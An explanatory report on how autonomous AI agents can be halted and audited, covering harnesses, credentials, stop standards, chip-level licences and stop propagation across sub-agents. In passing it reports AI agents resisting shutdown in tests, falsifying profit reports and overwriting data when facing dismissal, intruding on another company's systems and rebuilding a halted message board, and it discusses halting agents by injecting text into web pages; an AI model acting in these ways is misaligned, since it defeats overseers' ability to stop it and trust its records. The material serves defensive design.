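# Emergency shutdown and decision transparency for autonomous AI agents

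## What it means to stop an AI agent and to see its decisions

An AI agent is a computer system in which an AI model, usually a large language model, plans a task and carries it out by operating other software. It may read files, send messages, run code or move money, mostly without supervision from the people who set the task. People therefore need to be able to halt an agent that goes wrong. They also need to be able to find out what it has been doing, so that they know when to halt it and how much of its work to stop. These two requirements are usually called emergency shutdown and decision transparency, though both terms are somewhat vague.

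Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent has just instructed the bank to transfer €40,000 when a clerk notices that the invoice is a forgery and tells the agent to stop. If the agent obeys, it sends no further payments, but the bank already has the instruction and will still transfer the €40,000. If the clerk ends the program or unplugs the server instead, the money still goes, and the record of what the agent had already sent may be lost. Cancelling the agent's password at the bank blocks new payments but probably doesn't affect one the bank has accepted. Each of these is a reasonable meaning of "off", but the company still has to call the bank to get the money back. An *in-flight action* is an instruction that has already reached another system when the stop arrives. Such actions are a large part of why halting an agent is harder than closing a program.

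### The parts of an agentic system

The model is one component of an AI agent. It takes in text and produces text. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) gives the example of a model assigned to send an email. The model only produces a request, and the program with access to the email account determines whether the email is sent. That program is the *harness*, ordinary software that runs the model in a loop. It gives the model the task and the history so far, and the model responds with a request, such as to pay invoice 311. The harness executes the request if its rules allow it, adds the result to the history and calls the model again.

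The harness relies on several other components to carry out a request. Tools are the operations it can perform, such as browsing the web, running commands on a command line or making payments through a bank's interface. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let the agent use an account or service. The network connects the system to the outside world. The hardware is the computers that the system runs on, and the model often runs on a different company's computers from the harness. Together with the model and the harness, these components make up an *agentic system*.

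Perez concludes from the split between model and harness that a model's written refusal to shut down has no effect by itself. Because the harness is conventional software, it can be halted by conventional measures such as revoking a credential, closing an account, or cutting a connection. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, was much more pessimistic when he spoke to USA Today in September 2026. He compared the model to an actor and the harness to the stage and script. If one model becomes unavailable, the harness can switch to another from a different company or country. Because a harness may be only 20 or 30 lines of code and can run anywhere on the internet, Nguyen thinks the only guaranteed way to stop an agent is to shut down the internet.

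These two positions are closer than they look. Nguyen is describing a harness that nobody can locate, whereas the company in the example can list the machines its payment agent runs on and the accounts it uses. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told the same newspaper that a stop could be "trivially easy" at the scale of a single building or data centre. Even a runaway copy of the harness cannot pay anyone without a working credential at the bank. But Nguyen is right about the backup model. Even in quite ordinary systems, cutting off the model alone is a weak stop if the harness can switch to a second one.

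Many systems contain more than one agent. An *orchestrator* divides a job and assigns the pieces to other agents, called *sub-agents*. (Perez uses "orchestrator" differently, for the program that drives a model.) In the payments case, one sub-agent might read invoices while another checks suppliers' details and another pays. Each runs its own loop and may hold its own credentials, so if the orchestrator is halted, it assigns no new work, but the sub-agents continue the work they already have. A system can include many agents. Perez recounts an OpenAI test in July 2026 that involved about 1,200 at once.

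### Pause, throttle, stop, rollback, withdrawal

*Stop* here means any deliberate interruption of a running system. A *pause* is a stop that preserves the agent's task, history and usually its credentials so that work can resume where it left off. *Throttling* an agent lets it continue under tighter limits, such as fewer actions per minute, a lower payment limit or read-only access. Perez draws a similar distinction between hard stops, which revoke a system's identity and authorisations, and soft stops, which reduce its permissions or its access to tools.

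*Rollback* acts on the agent's effects rather than on the agent itself. Restoring a deleted file from a backup and recalling the €40,000 are both rollbacks. Rollback often works badly, as in one of Perez's scenarios, where an agent sells off an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. Unwinding completed trades is slow, costly and never quite complete.

*Withdrawal* takes a model or product out of service for everyone who uses it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A drawback of withdrawal as an emergency measure is that it affects many people who have nothing to do with the danger, yet does not stop a harness that can switch to another company's model.

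Several recent bills use the phrase "kill switch". USA Today calls it a catch-all for any guardrail that could prevent or disrupt an agent's unwanted action, so it can mean anything from a power cut to a human approval step.

### Stop categories and the safe state

Machine builders have had to define stopping more exactly. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, contains three categories of stop. The current text is a 2016 edition amended in 2021, according to the catalogue of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2026). According to Universal Robots' manual page *Stop Categories*, category 0 removes power immediately, category 1 brings the robot to a controlled stop and then removes power, and category 2 brings it to a controlled stop but leaves the drives powered. Wenglor's glossary entry *Stop Category* states that only categories 0 and 1 may be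 used for a shutdown in the event of danger.

The IEC wrote these categories for motors, so they apply to software only by analogy, though a useful one. A category 0 stop for the payment agent would cut its server's power or cancel every credential at once. This would be quick and wouldn't need the agent's cooperation, but it would leave work half-finished. In a category 1 stop, the harness would refuse new requests from the model, cancel or complete outstanding work, record anything left unresolved, and then give up its credentials. A category 2 stop would pause the agent but leave its credentials live. It is unsuitable for emergencies because the agent could still use a valid bank password to make another payment, just as a machine with power in its drives can move again.

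ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), is a companion standard from the International Organization for Standardization that covers the emergency button. It requires that a single human action be enough to start an emergency stop. The stop must hold until a person resets it, and resetting it must not restart the machine. The design must also let a person press the button without having to consider what will follow. The designer therefore has to ensure in advance that the stop ends the dangerous movement without creating new hazards, which may mean having the button trigger a predetermined shutdown sequence.

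The designer also has to decide how much each button stops, which is called its "span of control". Under ISO's rules, the default is the whole machine. If stopping all the linked machinery could create further hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily, a plant may have several buttons with overlapping spans, as long as people can tell which button covers what. Designers of systems with orchestrators and sub-agents face the same problem.

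A stop should bring an AI agent to a *safe state*, in which it does no further harm and leaves nothing dangerous half done. Switching a system off does not always make it safe. A chemical plant, for example, holds material at high temperature and pressure, and an abrupt halt can cause the release the operators wanted to prevent, so trained staff and automatic systems shut the plant down in a set order.

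Perez's starkest case is a railway accident. On a July evening in 2013, a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Its engineer had applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also relied on its air brakes, which a running locomotive kept under pressure. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, following the railway's instructions. With no engine running, the air pressure leaked away. Shortly before one in the morning, the train began to roll. It derailed in the middle of the town, and forty-seven people died. The firefighters had succeeded in stopping the engine, but the air brakes depended on it. Anyone about to switch off an AI agent similarly needs to find out what else depends on it running.

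### Four questions and four types of stop

Perez breaks any arrangement for stopping a dangerous technology into four questions about what can be stopped (technical affordances), who may stop it (interruption authority), what evidence or signal justifies triggering a stop (epistemic triggers), and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence (epistemic standing). He uses Anthropic's June withdrawal to show that one question can be settled while others are disputed. Anthropic had the means to cut off access, but whether the decision belonged to the company or the government was in dispute. The two also disagreed about the evidence. The government pointed to a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards, and Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known. A disagreement about who should have the last word on a model's safety lay behind both disputes.

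He then compares four types of stop, each with a typical case. In outline:

| Type of stop | What it is possible to stop | Who may stop it | On what evidence | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (escalator) | The whole machine, at once and as a rule safely | Anyone present | A hazard in plain view | Any bystander's |
| Sequenced (process plant) | The process, in a set order; an abrupt halt is itself a hazard | Qualified operators, regulators, courts | Thresholds set in advance | Certified experts' and officials' |
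| Networked (railway) | One train, with consequences for the trains around it | Passengers can raise the alarm; drivers and controllers act on it | Signals that the rule book assigns to each role | Passengers' and staff's |
| Distributed (agentic AI) | Parts of the system, at several sites; effects elsewhere persist | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for its own part | Mostly the company's own judgement, on evidence the system can corrupt | Split among developer, deployer and user |

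Even a simple emergency stop can fail. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Boston-area station and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. At Holland Park on the London Underground in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm. Between stations, a modern train alarm alerts the driver but does not apply the brakes, and about thirteen people who saw no response climbed out onto the track. Older railways had a stricter rule for missing signals. Under the 1898 rule book, a driver who ran over a detonator on the rails and received no further signal had to treat the absence of a signal as a danger signal.

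Stopping an agentic system may require a careful sequence, as at the plant, and coordination, as on the railway. It also requires some proof of who is giving the order. Perez mentions an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. The developer, the company that deploys the agent and the operator of the computers can each halt only part of the system.

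Unlike the other three types, an agentic AI system may act to prevent its own shutdown, whereas a train resists stopping only through momentum. In controlled tests, some models have interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, though Perez cautions that these tests show only that the behaviour is possible, not that it is common. If agents do this at all, shutdown must rely on controls they cannot alter, and the people who order it cannot simply trust an agent's own account of events.

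Perez concludes that stopping an AI system is fundamentally a sociotechnical and legal problem rather than an engineering one, which seems too strong for agents. In his own study of AI incidents, the element missing from agentic systems was mostly the technical capacity to stop them, while missing legal authority mattered more for other kinds of harm. This objection doesn't undermine his four questions, because the first is an engineering question and the legal power to halt a system is of little use without the means to do so.

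### Four kinds of transparency

Transparency concerns the questions about evidence and knowledge, which are answered from the *decision record*, the stored evidence of what an agent saw, considered, did and told other agents. The term "transparency" can refer to several different parts and uses of that record.

The most basic record of an agent's decisions is a log of its actions, showing which tool it used, when, with what inputs and with what result. The harness is the natural place to keep this log because every request passes through it before anything happens. The clerk with the forged invoice needs the log more than anything else, since it shows which payments have gone out and which are still waiting. The log has to be kept where the agent can't alter it. Perez cites a test in which financial agents facing dismissal falsified profit reports and overwrote the underlying data.

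Attribution links an action to a particular agent and to the person or company responsible for it. Even a good log can lack this information. When agents from OpenAI's July test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A victim can defend its own machines without attribution, but it needs to know whom to contact to have the agents stopped at their source.

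Readable reasoning concerns a model's *chain of thought*, the text it writes while working through a problem, before it answers or acts. Suppose the log shows that an agent paid a forged invoice. The chain of thought might show that the model took the invoice for genuine, which would be a reason to improve the invoice check, or that it noticed the mismatch and paid anyway, which would be a reason to halt every agent that runs on the same model. A model's *monitorability* is how far an observer can predict or detect its behaviour from its chain of thought and actions. Perez reports that the field itself considers this way of observing models fragile and thinks it may be lost.

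People affected by an agent's decision need a separate explanation of it. A supplier whose genuine invoice the agent rejected has little use for a tool log or pages of machine reasoning. The supplier wants to know who is responsible, why the payment failed and how to contest the decision. People affected by a stop want the same information. In June the government disclosed no specific national-security finding to support its order. Anthropic accepted that the state should be able to block unsafe deployments, but asked for a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

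## The points at which a running system can be cut off

The company with the forged invoice could interrupt its payment agent at six points, though none would recover the €40,000. Starting closest to the agent, it could send the agent a message, end the harness process, cancel credentials or block tools, cut the network connection, have the provider block its access to the model, or have the power turned off. A seventh point, the chip itself, has only been proposed. Stops further from the agent generally depend less on its cooperation but tend to halt more unrelated work.

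### A message to the agent

The mildest way to stop an agent is to tell it to stop. An operator types an instruction, the harness adds it to the conversation history, and the model reads it at the next call. This usually takes seconds, but if the harness is waiting for a long command to finish, the model won't see the message until then. A model that complies can wrap up its work in an orderly way and list what it left undone. But the agent's process keeps running, with its credentials and connections intact, so this method works only if the model complies.

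Anyone who can put text in front of an agent can try to use that text to stop it, even if they can't end the process on the computer where it runs. A shop, for example, controls the text on its own web pages, which a stranger's agent may read. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) tests whether text on a web page can halt an agent that is already carrying out a harmful task. Its benchmark, KILLBENCH, contains 550 harmful requests on seven simulated websites, in eight categories such as harassment, cybercrime and the collection of personal data. It also contains 250 harmless tasks to test whether the same text halts legitimate agents.

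The researchers tested four kinds of agent: one that reads only text, one that also processes images, one instructed to ignore halt messages, and one built on a downloadable model altered to remove its refusals. They ran each of the first three on four models (Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6), which makes thirteen combinations with the altered model. They then compared four kinds of text: a handwritten command, a legal warning, a string of characters optimised on a different model, and AutoGuard, a text that a learning algorithm picked from 100 candidates.

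KILLBENCH counts a run as a success only if the agent halts as soon as it reaches the text, before any harmful action. Some agents refuse the task before they reach the text, so the main score is the percentage of runs halted among those that reached it. AutoGuard halted the text-only agent on Grok 4.3 in 71.3% of all runs. About 4% of runs ended in such refusals, so the score is 74.4%.

Over the thirteen combinations, AutoGuard averaged 47.1%, the handwritten command 46.3%, the legal warning 22.6% and the optimised string 3.7%. Results varied widely. AutoGuard reached 98.1% against the image-reading agent on Grok 4.3, but averaged only 16.4% against agents instructed to ignore such messages. Across all the texts, GPT-5.2 halted about five times as often as Gemma 4. The legal warning halted the altered model in only 0.16% of runs, while AutoGuard halted it in 39.5%. Lee and colleagues think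 the warning works only on models trained to respect the law, which is the kind of training the alteration removed.

The harmless tasks are where the results look worst. The researchers ran these on GPT-5.2 alone:

| Text on the page | Harmful runs halted at once | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| Handwritten command | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| AutoGuard | 50.0% | 22.0% |
| Legal warning | 31.9% | 1.6% |
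| Optimised string | 6.1% | 48.4% |

A site that posted the handwritten command would halt about half of the malicious agents and nearly all of the legitimate ones. Lee and colleagues suggest placing the text only on sensitive pages, such as payment forms and bulk downloads, which would limit the damage but not make the text more selective. The halt rates are upper bounds, because the researchers put the text on the second page of every run, whereas a real agent might never open the page or might discard that part of it. They ran each combination only once, and only on web tasks. A text that works half the time may be better than nothing for a website with no other control over an agent, but a company stopping its own agent has much better options.

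### The harness, its credentials and its connections

The most direct cutoff point is the harness process. The machine's administrator can end it in about a second, and the model cannot prevent this because the program that calls it is no longer running. But sub-agents, scheduled jobs and programs that the agent launched earlier may keep running. Many servers also run a supervisor, a small program that restarts any process that ends unexpectedly. The administrator has to disable the supervisor too, or the payment agent may restart while the clerk is still calling the bank.

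This stop is cleaner if the agent and everything it launches run inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and limited permissions, because the administrator can then shut down the whole sandbox at once. Digital Watch's *NVIDIA introduces infrastructure-level security model for autonomous AI agents* describes a runtime that enforces an agent's limits at this level, outside both the model and the application. But *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the documentation of Amazon's Bedrock service, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI, and found that only OpenAI supplied a complete sandbox of its own for agents. The other three mostly gave customers guidance on building one. The deploying company therefore usually has to set up the sandbox beforehand for this kind of stop to be available.

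Ending the process works only on machines the company can find. Cancelling credentials also works against copies it can't find, because a bank, for example, rejects a cancelled key wherever the request comes from. The agent keeps running, though, and can still use any account whose credentials remain valid.

For that reason the company needs to know which credentials the agent has. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends that companies take an inventory of their agents, divide them into small groups and give each workload its own identity, so that they can revoke its access. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular, another security company, adds that the agent's identity should be separate from that of the person who launched it. If the payment agent logs in as the clerk, cancelling its access also locks out the clerk, just when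 the company needs the clerk to undo the payment.

Revoking a credential does not always cut off an agent immediately. Some services check the credential against a central list at every request, so the agent's next request fails. Others issue a signed token and accept it until it expires, so a cancelled agent may keep its access for minutes or hours. Sherlock's solution is short-lived credentials, a simple form of lease. Salesforce's MuleSoft already sells a stop that works by blocking credentials, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

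A company can also block tools without touching the accounts behind them. Sherlock recommends sending all of an agent's tool calls through a gateway, a server that inspects each call and watches for signs of trouble such as a sudden burst of requests or repeated refusals of permission. The gateway can also refuse calls, so when the operator closes it, the model still produces requests but none reach a tool. The gateway also allows a partial stop, which is probably what the clerk wants, because the agent could lose its payment tool while keeping read access to the list of payments it has sent. But a gateway only governs calls that pass through it, so an agent that can also run commands on an ordinary machine may have another route to the internet.

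Cutting the network closes those routes as well. A network administrator blocks the machine's traffic at a firewall or switch, which takes seconds. The agent loses its remote tools, and also its model if another company hosts it. If the model runs on the same machine as the harness, the agent can still read, change and delete local files. The cut may also lock out administrators who work remotely and interrupt the copying of logs to safe storage, so a good design keeps a separate connection for both. Chip makers have begun to move these controls into hardware, which should make them harder to change for an agent that has gained control of a server. NVIDIA (2026) advertises equipment that enforces network and file-access rules at up to 800 gigabits per second, but this is the manufacturer's own figure and measures throughput, not how well the equipment contains an agent.

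### The model service and its substitutes

When another company hosts the model, that company can refuse to run it. Ansari describes escalating measures in which the provider first limits a customer's rate of requests, then suspends the customer, then retires a version of the model for everyone, and in a catastrophe closes the whole service. Providers already limit request rates for billing and to prevent abuse. Anthropic, for instance, allows customers on its lowest paid tier 50 requests a minute and those on a higher tier 4,000. A provider could presumably lower a customer's limit to zero, and the harness would then get an error at its next request.

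Ansari rates this off-switch "currently deployable", the top grade on his four-point scale. The grade means that a major provider already uses the commercial basis for a mechanism, not that the mechanism is good enough for a regulator to rely on. The evidence for an emergency stop is thinner than the grade suggests. Much of what he cites from Amazon, OpenAI and Google is about retiring old models with advance notice to customers, which is close to the opposite of an emergency. Anthropic's policy of throttling, suspending and finally terminating a customer's access is closer to an emergency stop.

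Suspension stops calls to one provider, but the harness can still switch to another model, as Nguyen warned. The switch is easy because the harness keeps the history of the task as text, which a different model can read and continue from. Many companies build in this kind of fallback so that an outage at one provider doesn't halt their business. A suspension at one company may also leave the same model available from another, since customers can reach OpenAI's models through Amazon and Microsoft, and Anthropic's through Google.

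A substitute can also make things worse. In the KILLBENCH runs with no halting text, GPT-5.2 carried 37.8% of the harmful requests through to the end, while Gemma 4 carried through 99.5%. A harness that fell back from GPT-5.2 to Gemma 4 would have replaced a model that often refuses with one that almost never does. A different substitute could reduce the harm, for example by being too weak to complete the task. An operator who cuts off a model without checking the fallback list doesn't know which will happen.

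Substituting a second provider's model requires a running harness, a working account with that provider and a network route to it. The deploying company can remove all three, but the first provider can remove none and may not know that a fallback exists. A provider that suspends a customer over its agent's behavior should therefore also tell the customer to stop the harness.

Openly downloadable models have no provider that can cut them off. Their developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with suitable hardware can copy the file and run it. The copy runs without contacting the developer, who therefore has no account to suspend or request to refuse. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that nobody can recall or patch such a model after release, and that people can remove or forge the information that shows where it came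 from. Safeguards inside the model can't replace a shutdown switch, because further training can remove them. The altered model in KILLBENCH was the most popular of its kind on a public website.

If the payment agent ran on a downloaded model, the company could still end its process and the bank could still reject its key, but nobody could stop every copy of the model at once. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today" and advised companies to control their own agents and keep other people's agents out. This advice is sensible for a company but gives a government little help with a dangerous model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

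### The data centre's power

Cutting the power does not depend on any software. Once someone opens the breakers and disconnects the backup batteries and generators, every machine in the data centre stops within seconds. Anything held only in working memory is lost, which may include the latest part of the decision record.

Vermeer told USA Today that a company that shuts down a data centre to stop one agent halts everything running there and risks liability and angry customers. If the company is not liable for the harm the agent does while the company hesitates, he said, it might never be rational to shut the data centre down. That seems right for a large shared facility. In practice, the operator would probably try turning off something smaller first, such as a single server or rack.

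Cutting power also works only locally. Axios points out that strong AI systems run across multiple computers and systems, so there is no single plug to pull. Cloud services are often set up to restart failed work at another site. Customers pay for this feature, but it can also restart an agent that someone has tried to stop by cutting power.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) considers the extreme case, in which an AI system has escaped its owner's control and is copying itself. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a coordinated international halt to dangerous AI development. They say the first step is to find the hardware, perhaps from the system's internet address. If the copies are all in data centres, shutting them down is "relatively technically straightforward". If they have spread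 to personal computers, it is unclear whether anyone could shut them down. The measures they list for further research include turning off parts of the electrical grid, weapons that disable electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, and large-scale cyberattacks.

Those measures would shut down hospitals and water pumps along with the agent, so they would not leave the world in a safe state, except perhaps compared with something even worse. Barnett and colleagues suggest more practical measures for the period before a system has spread. Cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms could check that their customers are real people, which would make it harder for a runaway system to rent computers or earn money. Stock markets and power grids could have circuit breakers that contain a cascading failure whatever caused it. These wouldn't stop the agent, but they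 would limit the damage it does when nobody can find it.

### The chip

To cut the power, people have to find and reach the machines. Chips can be moved, and some buyers obtain them in breach of export controls. Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. The alternative is a chip that works only while it keeps receiving permission.

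*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research organisation in Washington, proposed an early version of a cut-off built into the chip. Its main concern was the smuggling of AI chips. Every high-performance data-centre chip would have a hardened security module, which would check that the chip's built-in software was genuine and up to date. Where required, the module would also check that the chip had a current "operating licence", a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. If either check failed, the module would block the chip. Phones and some commercial hardware already use similar checks.

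CNAS proposed introducing this in three stages. The first would be a software update for chips going to countries where smuggling is likely. The second would be chips that show lasting evidence of tampering, which would be enough wherever inspectors can visit occasionally. The third would be chips that resist tampering outright. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) designed the software stage and estimated that existing chips could support it within a year if they had certain common security features, which NVIDIA's widely used H100 appeared to have. The design's weakness is that it depends entirely on a few components, which a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip could target.

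Petrie's 2025 design removes that weak point by spreading the check over the whole chip. Each chip would contain thousands of small "security blocks", each of which controls some simple but essential piece of the chip's logic, such as an adder or a switch that routes data. A block works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, and its piece of logic does not run.
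2. The block generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use, and the chip sends it to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authoriser, which might be a national regulator or a group of countries under a treaty, approves the request by signing a licence for that nonce with a secret key.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
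5. Every operation subtracts one from the allowance. At zero the logic stops until a new licence arrives.

The nonce prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. It has 128 bits, giving about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. With 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips, and two licences per block per day for five years, the authoriser would issue about 36 trillion licences. The chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is roughly 1 in 10²⁵. The block stores only a public key, so it contains no secret for an attacker to extract.

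The blocks would take up little space. Petrie puts each at about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 would be barely enough once designers add the protections that payment cards need against electrical interference and eavesdropping. Even if the blocks had to be several times larger, they would occupy only a few per cent of the chip, so this objection has more to do with cost than with whether the approach could work.

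However, the design has serious limits as an emergency stop for an agent. Withholding a licence does nothing until the allowance runs out, and Petrie suggests licences that last for days so that a broken connection doesn't halt legitimate work. The forged invoice would be paid long before then. The block also can't be limited to one agent's work, since Petrie mentions licences for particular workloads only as a future extension. His stated goal is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, and a design could meet that goal while still allowing someone to unlock the handful of chips that a single agent needs.

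It could still be useful alongside a power cut. The allowance returns to zero whenever a chip loses power, so a chip that someone has switched off can't start again without a fresh licence. This would help against the automatic restarts that undermine a simple power cut, and it resembles the rule that an emergency stop on machinery must hold until a person resets it.

None of these controls exists yet at the strength its proponents want. In his hardware study, Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms and classed embedded off-switches and remote disablement as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. He classed a cloud company's power to suspend a customer as "currently deployable". Barnett and colleagues reach a similar result on their own scale, rating data-centre controls high in readiness and on-chip controls low.

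CNAS sounds more optimistic, saying that much of the required functionality is already in wide use. The disagreement is mostly about which attacker the chips must resist. The security features on an H100 protect cloud customers from one another but do little against an owner who has physical access to the chip and wants to defeat them. CNAS accepts that existing features need hardening and estimates that this would take leading firms between 18 months and four years. Ansari adds about four more years for enough of the new chips to reach data centres. On those figures, a programme that began in late 2026 would have wide coverage between 2032 and 2034.

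### When the stop itself is the target

A common objection is that a switch able to halt important systems is an attractive target. An attacker might disable it to keep a dangerous system running, or trigger it to shut down systems that people need. KILLBENCH shows how easy it can be to trigger a switch that works by message, since anyone who can write on a web page could post the handwritten command and halt nearly every legitimate agent that reads it.

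The objection is fairly weak for stops inside a single company. Someone who has stolen an administrator's account can end the payment agent's process, but could already have done much worse with the same account, so the stop adds little to what the company has to protect. The objection is stronger for chip licences because they would create a power over a very large number of machines that nobody has today.

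Petrie argues that embedded blocks reverse the defender's usual disadvantage. An attacker normally needs to succeed only once, but here the attacker has to defeat most of the thousands of blocks on a chip without damaging it. This argument covers attacks on the chip but not theft of the authoriser's secret key, because a thief could use the key to issue unlimited licences that every block would accept. Destroying all copies of the key would stop the chips permanently, and cutting their connection to the authoriser would stop them until it was restored.

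His remedies are backups in several countries, separate keys for separate batches of chips, emergency delivery of licences by satellite or on physical storage devices, and a rule that several independent parties must sign each licence. Requiring more signatures gives better protection against stolen keys but makes a hostile or accidental shutdown easier. Suppose five governments hold keys and any three must sign. A thief then needs three keys to forge a licence, and the chips stop only if three governments refuse to sign or lose their keys. If all five must sign, a thief needs all five keys, but any one government can stop every chip in the scheme.

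States might also tamper with chips, but Ansari doubts that even a well-equipped state could alter thousands of them one at a time. He worries more about a hidden flaw inserted during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run. He concludes that the aim should be to make chips on which tampering leaves evidence for inspectors, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that checks nuclear material. But that agency works with the consent of the states it inspects and can't switch off their reactors. Countries that import chips would have to accept that a few foreign governments could disable their computers, and Ansari thinks many would refuse. He therefore rates remote disablement as politically "speculative", his lowest grade.

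CNAS (2024) acknowledged in a later publication that whether mechanisms of this kind are desirable depends on their design, and gave the security module in Apple's phones as a good example. But that module protects the phone's owner, whereas a licence that a foreign regulator can withhold restricts the owner, so the comparison is less reassuring than it looks. The objection generally gets stronger as one control covers more systems. It is a good reason to prefer many narrow stops controlled by the companies that run agents, and to treat a worldwide switch as a possible last resort for cases those stops can't reach.

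The times in the comparison below start when someone has decided to act and has access to the control. Actions already under way go ahead in every case unless the receiving system cancels them.

| Point of interruption | What the operator does | What halts | How fast | What continues | Who holds the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Gives an instruction the agent will read | The task, if the model complies | At the next model call | The process, credentials and connections | Anyone whose text the agent reads |
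| Harness process | Ends the process or shuts its sandbox | The agent's loop | About a second | Other copies; programs outside the sandbox | Administrator of the machine |
| Credentials and tools | Revokes keys or closes the gateway | Use of those accounts and tools | At the next request, or when a token expires | The agent; any other access it has | Account administrator, or the service itself |
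| Network | Blocks the machine's traffic | Remote tools and remote models | Seconds | Work on local files; a local model | Network administrator |
| Model service | Suspends the account or cuts its quota to zero | Calls to that provider | At the next request | The harness, with any substitute model | Model provider |
| Data-centre power | Cuts the supply and the backup | Everything on the site | Seconds | Copies at other sites | Data-centre operator |
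| Chip licence (proposed) | Withholds the next licence | All work on the chip | Up to days | Chips without the mechanism | Manufacturer, regulator or group of states |

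## Making a stop reach every agent and end safely

If an operator stops only the orchestrator, its sub-agents keep running. In the payments company, the sub-agent that pays suppliers would keep paying them until it ran out of invoices. An agent left running like this is called an *orphan*.

Work can continue after every agent has stopped. The invoice reader may have put approved invoices in a queue for another program to pick up later, or scheduled a task that pays the landlord every Friday. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, use "carrier" for anything that can keep an agent's authority alive after the agent has ended, including queued messages, timers, reservations and credentials created from other credentials. In their main example, an agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside service. The operator cancels the task,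 gets a confirmation, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit. All of this information is accurate, but none of it covers the queue, and a worker on another machine then picks up the message and completes the reservation.

Zhu and Wang list what the usual signs of a stop leave open. In outline:

| What the operator sees | What it establishes | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A confirmed cancellation | The task's server accepted or attempted the cancellation | Sub-tasks and messages already sent take effect |
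| An exited process | One program has ended | Remote tasks, queues and scheduled jobs continue |
| A revoked token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Credentials derived from it still work; accepted jobs go ahead |
| One service with nothing pending | That service was clear when it reported | A message on its way from another service arrives |

Even with a single agent, an action can take effect after the run has been cancelled. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source frameworks, the libraries that developers use to build harnesses. He wrote small programs with no model in them, cancelled each run while a tool was working, and checked whether the tool's action still took effect after the framework had reported the cancellation. On all five Python frameworks, the action still took effect when the tool was making a call that the framework couldn't interrupt. Tools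 written to be interruptible stopped cleanly on the three Python frameworks where he tried them, but not on the JavaScript version of LangGraph. The tests show that late actions can happen but don't measure how often, though Khan also found two public reports from users whose cancelled runs had continued. An operator who sees "cancelled" on the screen should assume that each agent may still take one more action.

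### Four ways to pass on a stop

A *broadcast* sends one command to every agent's harness at the same time. It is the quickest method when it works, but the operator needs a list of every agent and a way to address them all. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) compared the controls built into seven frameworks and protocols. A2A, a protocol through which agents hand tasks to one another, has no command to cancel everything, so the operator must list the tasks on each server and cancel them one at a time. In the paper's own tests across three sites, about one stop command in a hundred took 2.3 seconds or longer to reach the busiest site.

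If an agent's harness doesn't receive a broadcast stop message, the agent keeps running. The operator will notice only if every harness has to confirm the stop and someone checks the confirmations against the list of agents. Even then, an agent missing from the list will go unnoticed. A broadcast also doesn't reach agents that start later. In July 2026, newly started OpenAI agents rebuilt an unsanctioned message board within two days of a halt. The stop should therefore also stay in force, with each harness checking for it before starting an agent.

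Cancellation can instead travel down the chain of delegation. The orchestrator's harness cancels its sub-agents, and their harnesses cancel the workers below them. The operator doesn't need a complete list, because each parent records its own children. But one lost message or crashed sub-agent stops the cancellation from reaching the agents below it. The orchestrator's harness also has to stay up until its children confirm, because if the operator ends it first, it can't pass the cancellation on.

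The receiver of a stop request may also keep working. Zhan and colleagues note that under MCP, a protocol that connects agents to tools, a receiver "is not obligated to actually stop the work". Temporal, an engine for running long tasks, delivers a cancellation only when a worker reports in. In Khan's test, one worker reported in regularly and stopped without acting. An otherwise identical worker never reported in and completed its action after the cancellation.

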